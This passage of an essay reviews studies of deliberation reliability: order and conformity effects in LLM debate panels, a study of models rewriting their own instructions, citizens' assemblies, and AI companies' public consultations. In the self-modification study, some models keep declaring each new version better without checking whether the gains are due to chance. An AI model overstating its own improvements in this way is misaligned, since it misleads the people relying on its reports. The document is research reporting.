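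In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and could then revise their own. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict on 3.1 percent of dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6 percent when paired with Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised theirs on 28 to 41 percent, depending on the other model.

These figures understate the contrast because they include dilemmas on which the models agreed immediately. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 33.9 percent of dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict on about 83 percent of those, and GPT-4.1 on about 9 percent. GPT-4.1 was also more lenient at first, blaming only the other people in 79 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about 55 percent for Claude and 51 percent for Gemini. Adding GPT-4.1 to a panel could therefore make the panel's verdicts more lenient, even if GPT-4.1's arguments were no better than the other models'.

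In the other format, the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement after one round nearly 90 percent of the time when Claude went first, but only 40 percent of the time when GPT-4.1 did, which is less often than when neither had seen the other's answer. GPT-4.1, which had hardly ever changed its verdict in the first format, now tended to go along with the model that had just answered.

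A statistical model of all the debates separates these two tendencies. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and 9.2 times as high if another model had given it earlier in the same round. If GPT-4.1 was otherwise equally likely to give either of two verdicts, seeing one earlier speaker choose one of them would raise the probability of that verdict from 50 to about 90 percent. The multiplier for an earlier speaker's verdict was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude was almost unaffected.

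When all three models took turns, nearly every debate reached agreement, but speaking order still affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70 percent of dilemmas ended with a verdict that only the other people were at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Because the dilemmas were the same, this is clear evidence of path dependence, though it resembles the effect of a persuasive first speaker more than that of hearing cases in a different order.

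The models' reasons also became more alike as they reached agreement. Another model labeled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30 to 60 percent when they began by disagreeing and later agreed, but by only 6 to 17 percent when they never agreed. This overlap may not reflect real agreement, because models can adopt each other's reasons along with a verdict they reached because of who spoke first.

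Newer models have replaced all three, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. They also ran each experiment only once, so individual verdicts might change in a rerun. They tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which revised its own verdict as rarely as GPT-4.1 but did not conform to earlier speakers. Seeing another model's verdict in the same round roughly halved DeepSeek's odds of choosing that verdict. Order effects therefore vary between models, and developers would need to measure them again whenever they changed the models on a panel.

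When the researchers told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models revised their verdicts more often but agreed no more often. Similarly, a small Llama model revised its verdicts more than any other model and still failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 percent of its debates. Its new verdict often still differed from its opponent's.

### Models that revise themselves

A model can also reflect alone and decide when to stop, much like the user in QACI. Stroganov (2026) tested this with six models in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Each model started with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before every conversation). It could write new instructions, try them in test conversations, and then adopt them or declare that it had converged. Each model did three runs with no goal, three with the goal of becoming happier, and three with the goal of becoming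 better in whatever sense it chose. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

Declaring convergence meant only that the model had chosen to stop. To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took questions that the models had used to test themselves while trying to improve. Each model answered them again under the old and new instructions, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

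| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Average final version | New version better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The choice of model for the reflection usually mattered more than the model's goal. The goal still had some effect, since models declared convergence in 15 of 18 runs without a goal, compared with 7 of 18 in which they tried to become better.

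Among the models that kept going, Grok-4 added items to a list of virtues and described adding the words "health literacy" as a real step forward. In one run aimed at happiness, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a series of identities, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each criticized the one before, and the same identities returned every four or five versions. More reflection would probably have produced more cycles rather than an endpoint.

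Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101. The instructions stayed about the same length, but roughly 30 percent of the distinct words were new in each new version. In the blind test, there was no clear difference between the answers before and after any of the 20 changes sampled from GPT-4o's runs. So the wording never settled, even though the answers hardly seemed to change.

The three values that recurred in most runs of every model were clarity, curiosity and honesty. One Claude Sonnet run ended with just eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

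This agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that reflection leads different minds to the same values, because the three shared values were already in the first version of the instructions each model wrote. When Stroganov asked the unmodified models directly about their values, each of the five still available gave answers closer to its own final instructions than to any other model's. The models seem mostly to have written down values they had already learned in training, and much of that training was similar.

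A single model did not always arrive at the same values either. The overlap between two sets of values, measured as the number they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.59 for final instructions from the same model and 0.48 for those from different models. The difference is statistically clear but not large. These figures compare the values stated in the instructions, and a model can write that it values honesty without becoming more honest.

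Stopping early looks sensible for the Claude models in the blind test, but most of their improvement came from the first set of instructions. They made only six later changes in the tested runs, which were as likely to make the answers worse as better. Across all the models, the first set of instructions beat having none in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

None of the models considered that a test result might be due to chance. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations and found no case in which a model repeated a test to check an apparent improvement. At version 100, GPT-4o was still explaining why its latest instructions were better than the previous ones.

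## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations in practice

Stroganov could run the same model nine times and compare the results, but a government can usually run a citizens' assembly only once because assemblies are expensive. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that researchers have documented well over a thousand mini-publics, and it treats each panel as one random draw from all the panels that would meet the organizers' quotas. The verdict therefore depends partly on chance, even with a perfect lottery. If 52 percent of the public would favor a proposal after deliberating, a random panel of 101 people will have a majority for it only about 66 percent of the time.

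### Three assemblies on electoral reform

Between 2004 and 2007, British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario each asked an assembly of ordinary citizens to recommend a way of electing the legislature. These assemblies are about as close as real politics gets to running one long procedure several times. *Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand* (Hayward, 2013) and *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French, 2012) describe what happened.

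Both Canadian provinces used *first past the post*, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. Their assemblies considered two main alternatives. Under the *single transferable vote* (STV), voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. Under *mixed member proportional* voting (MMP), voters elect a local member and vote for a party, and extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote.

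| Assembly | Members | Existing system | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 | First past the post | STV | 57.7% support in 2005, short of the required 60%; 39% in 2009 |
| Netherlands, 2006 | 143 | Proportional representation | Keep it, with changes | The government declined in 2008 |
| Ontario, 2006–07 | 103 | First past the post | MMP | 37% support in 2007 |

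British Columbia's citizens' assembly voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, and Ontario's voted 94 to 8 for mixed-member proportional representation, according to FairVote's *Ontario Will Vote on Proportional Voting*. Because these nearly unanimous panels chose different systems, near-unanimity within one panel is weak evidence that another would reach the same conclusion.

The Dutch result adds little to the comparison, because the Netherlands already had proportional representation and its assembly decided early to keep it. The two Canadian assemblies started from the same system. Fournier and colleagues, who studied all three assemblies in *When Citizens Decide* (2011), attribute the different recommendations to differences between the communities. In British Columbia, a party won a majority of seats in 1996 with fewer votes than its main rival, and the opposition won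 only two seats in 2001. Ontario had no recent "wrong winner", as Stephenson and Tanguay point out in *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*. This could explain why British Columbians were keener on reform, but not why their assembly preferred STV to MMP, since either system would have made such results much less likely.

French quotes Fournier and colleagues' further explanation that the members "valued different objectives". But the assemblies' own accounts are quite similar. The *FAQ* of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform lists local representation, proportionality and voter choice as the values behind its choice. *The Ballot* (2007), a newsletter of the Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, explains that members wanted to combine proportionality with local representation. Voter choice may account for the difference, because STV lets people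 choose between candidates of the same party, while under Ontario's proposal the parties would have fixed the order of their lists. However, Ontario's members also applied voter choice as a principle, so two groups with much the same values can evidently recommend different systems.

The procedures in Ontario and British Columbia also differed. Rose, the academic director who led the teaching in Ontario, describes that assembly in *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*. A committee of politicians gave Ontario's members eight principles for judging electoral systems, and the members added a ninth. They had four weekends for the main decisions and often felt rushed. British Columbia's members had a whole summer between the public hearings and the deliberations, and one participant recalled that they spent it debating the two systems online (openparliament.ca, 2016).

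Hayward reports that British Columbia's members shifted from MMP to STV during the deliberation phase. If they had voted before then, both provinces' assemblies would probably have recommended MMP, and observers might have cited the match as evidence that such assemblies are reliable.

French asks whether a second assembly in British Columbia, with the same resources, would also have chosen STV, but nobody convened one. Ontario came closer to such a test in November 2006, when 103 high school students spent five days on the same question. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *The Ballot* (2006) reports that 57 percent of them recommended MMP, 30 percent STV and 13 percent a third system. But Rose helped to teach both the students and the main assembly, and FairVote notes that the students had applied online, so they were not a random sample. They also presented their choice to the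 main assembly before it decided, according to a speaker on openparliament.ca. The two groups' agreement could easily reflect the shared teacher or the students' influence.

### Juries that heard the same evidence

Citizens' juries are smaller and cheaper than assemblies, so researchers can sometimes run two at once. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues held two three-day juries in Greater Manchester on whether researchers should be able to use patient records (*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, 2018). Each jury had 17 members, and both heard the same five witnesses.

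All but one of the 34 jurors supported such use. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, 6 wanted to include only patients who opted in, and 3 wanted no consent process. The juries gave similar reasons, but one was more willing to share records and the other wanted patients to have more control. Seventeen jurors became more willing to share data for public benefit, and two became less willing. Both juries heard the same witnesses, who could have misled them both, just as the shared briefing could have misled the earlier panels.

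van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran five-day juries of 18 people in Manchester and Coventry. Jurors chose between three AI systems for each of four uses. The most accurate system gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys, 86 and 92 percent of jurors chose the most accurate system. For criminal justice, the fully explainable system got the most votes, with 42 percent.

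The two juries voted alike on three of the four uses. On job recruitment, Manchester split evenly between the systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the intermediate system. A government that had commissioned only one jury would have received a clear recommendation from Coventry but none from Manchester. If the 36 votes were shuffled randomly between the two cities, a gap that large would appear about 2 percent of the time. With four uses to compare, the chance of at least one such gap is about 7 percent, so it could be luck. It could also come from differences between the cities or from a few persuasive jurors.

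Another way to test reliability is to bring the same people back. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed jurors' pseudonyms so that they didn't realize they had deliberated together before, then gave them similar cases. The juries were as consistent as individuals. This suggests that the randomness of conversation doesn't make a jury's decisions unreliable, but it doesn't show that a jury of different people would reach the same ones.

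### How organizers influence the result

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery from the people who volunteer. Ontario's election office sent more than 120,000 letters, and 7,033 people, about 6 percent, agreed to be considered. A contributor to *How representative is it really?* puts the average acceptance rate for mini-publics at about 5 percent. Rose suspects that a letter about electoral reform appealed more to people who already wanted it. If the public were evenly divided, but 8 percent of those who wanted change volunteered and only 4 percent of those who didn't, two-thirds of the volunteers would want change, and quotas for age and gender wouldn't correct this.

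Near the end of Ontario's assembly, 16 of its 103 members preferred the existing system to MMP, compared with 63 percent of voters in the referendum. The members may have learned something that the voters hadn't, or they may have been unusual from the start. Organizers can reduce this uncertainty by selecting people partly on their initial opinions, as the organizers of both pairs of British juries did when they matched jurors to national surveys. Other differences remain, since 89 percent of the jurors in Manchester and Coventry had answered an advertisement on a job website.

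Some people drop out after the lottery. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examines 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and finds that dropout was higher among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education. Organizers often choose replacements in advance, and the paper presents an algorithm that picks them according to who is likely to leave. In Ontario's assembly, however, no members left in eight months.

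Experts have an opportunity to influence people who know little about a subject. French describes the first lecture to British Columbia's assembly, in which the research director contrasted an adversarial system that reduces choices to "for or against" with consensual systems that represent many opinions. In that day's discussion groups, an observer found members already sympathetic to consensual systems, though they may have held this view before they arrived. In Ontario, 93 percent of members rated the staff's presentation of the options as very or somewhat unbiased, but members new to the subject could hardly notice what a lecture left out.

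Evidence from Yukon suggests that the teacher alone does not determine what an assembly recommends. Rose was also academic director of Yukon's assembly, according to Queen's University's *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote* (2025). Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite* records that the assembly's 38 members recommended ranked ballots in 2024, whereas Ontario's assembly had chosen an MMP system. However, Yukon is very different from Ontario, and Rose's teaching may have changed in the 17 years between the two assemblies.

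Whoever sets the agenda can have a large effect before anyone speaks. A project board spent nine months refining the question for the juries on patient records, and the project's sponsors included a national institute for health-data research. The first ballot offered three versions of "yes", one "no" and "other". A ballot with three versions of "no" might have produced a different result, though the jurors heard a witness who argued for stricter control and may well have had good reasons for their nearly unanimous support. Politicians make similar choices when they commission a panel. *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?* (Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found no clear ideological pattern among the European parties that adopted mini-publics early, but parties with different ideologies chose different designs.

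### When the public votes on the same question

Support in a referendum doesn't measure how good an assembly's reasons are, which limits its value as an independent check. British Columbians voted twice on the same proposal from their citizens' assembly, and support fell from 57.7 to 39 percent although the assembly's reasons had not changed.

The first vote wasn't an independent check on the assembly's judgment either, because many voters were relying on that judgment. French cites research by Cutler and colleagues, who found that many voters supported STV because they learned that the assembly consisted of ordinary people like themselves. Fournier and colleagues also estimated that the reforms would have done much better if all voters had been as informed as the best-informed ones. French replies that people who already disliked the electoral system may have been more likely to read about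 the proposals, in which case informing everyone else might not have changed many votes.

Ireland's votes on abortion are the most famous apparent match between a citizens' assembly and the public, but the public was about 20 points less favorable to changing the constitution's near-total ban. In 2017, 87 percent of the 99-member assembly voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and in the 2018 referendum 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove it. The apparent match comes from comparing the referendum with a different assembly vote, in which 64 percent of voting members recommended legal abortion without restriction as to reason, generally with a time limit. The referendum let parliament legislate but did not settle what the law would permit.

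The match is also ambiguous because voters might have supported repeal without any assembly, the assembly might have persuaded them, or both groups might have responded to the same stories and arguments. Another Irish assembly recommended constitutional changes on gender equality in 2021, but voters rejected two related amendments by large margins in 2024. The government had changed the wording, so these votes were not a clear test of the assembly's recommendations either.

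From October 2019 to June 2020, the 150 members of France's climate convention, chosen by lot, worked on ways to cut emissions fairly and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and the government weakened others. The members later rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. In polls, the public supported many of the measures but strongly opposed a lower speed limit on highways.

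The public had not spent nine months studying emissions, so its opposition doesn't show that the convention was wrong about speed limits. If assemblies always agreed with opinion polls, there would be little reason to hold them. To find out whether the members had learned something or were just unusual, organizers could give a new random panel the same material and compare its conclusions with the convention's.

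Political acceptance also depends on how authorities respond. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) found that people consider a decision fairer if a mini-public was involved, but mainly when the authorities follow its advice. Yukon's government has not yet shown whether it will follow its assembly's advice. About 56 percent of voters backed ranked ballots in a non-binding vote in November 2025, and in April 2026 assembly members wrote to the premier asking him to respect the result (CKRW, 2026).

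### Consultations by AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. They used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Because they received no expert evidence and could not reply to one another, the exercise was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly.

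The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its answers during training. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's version. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A small model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This was a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

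Meta's community forums involved more deliberation. The company ran them as online deliberative polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The results were advisory, and it is hard to trace any particular change in Meta's models to them.

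In 2023, OpenAI funded outside teams to design democratic processes for deciding what rules AI should follow. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews several projects from that period. In one, participants talked individually with a chatbot, which condensed each conversation into a few values. In another, people discussed policies online, and a language model drafted new ones from the statements that caused the least disagreement. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions without deliberating with each other. It then revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

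The consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI had the clearest effects on a model or its rules, but they involved the least deliberation. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry spent five days on a single question about AI, though no developer had agreed to build what they recommended. A company could combine long deliberation with a direct effect on a model by committing in advance to train one on a jury's principles. It could then ask the jurors whether the model's answers were what they had meant.

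### Panels without organized conflict

In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that proposals like these offer democracy with the politics removed. AI companies ask the public awkward questions, such as how a chatbot should treat disputed opinions, but not who controls the release of new models or who gets the profits. The panel is unelected and has usually dissolved by the time the public hears its conclusions, and the company can ignore it. In its 2023 call for proposals, OpenAI said the experiments were not meant to be binding, "at least for now".

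Farrell's deeper objection is that real democracy consists largely of groups struggling over power and resources. Parties, unions and campaigns last for years, so their members have reasons to compromise today in the hope of doing better next time. Members of a temporary panel lack that incentive. In the United States, doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for about ten years over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, and eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept. The juries in Manchester and Coventry also considered kidney transplants, but their organizers screened out anyone with a special or conflicting interest. This probably made discussion easier, but it excluded some of the people with the most at stake.

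Defenders can reply that organized politics has its own distortions, including unequal money and influence. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that mini-publics deliberate well, can overcome polarization and are not easily manipulated by how elites frame an issue. It proposes that assemblies decide on behalf of a population whether to consent to uses of its data. British Columbia's assembly had some power, because the government had promised a referendum on whatever change it recommended.

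Mini-publics can also discuss serious conflicts. *What Happens When Minipublics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place* compares two in Northern Ireland, one on the territory's constitutional status and the other on social care. Participants rated the quality of deliberation higher on the constitutional question, but fewer reported changing their minds. Those who didn't may have understood their opponents better and still had good reasons to disagree, or their loyalties may have kept them from reconsidering.

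Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but use them to help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Their proposal answers part of Farrell's objection because it supports lasting political groups instead of replacing them. It would not produce a verdict that developers could treat as a population's extrapolated values. But a panel that separates people from their unions, congregations and parties may not produce one either, if people work out what they value partly by acting together over many years.
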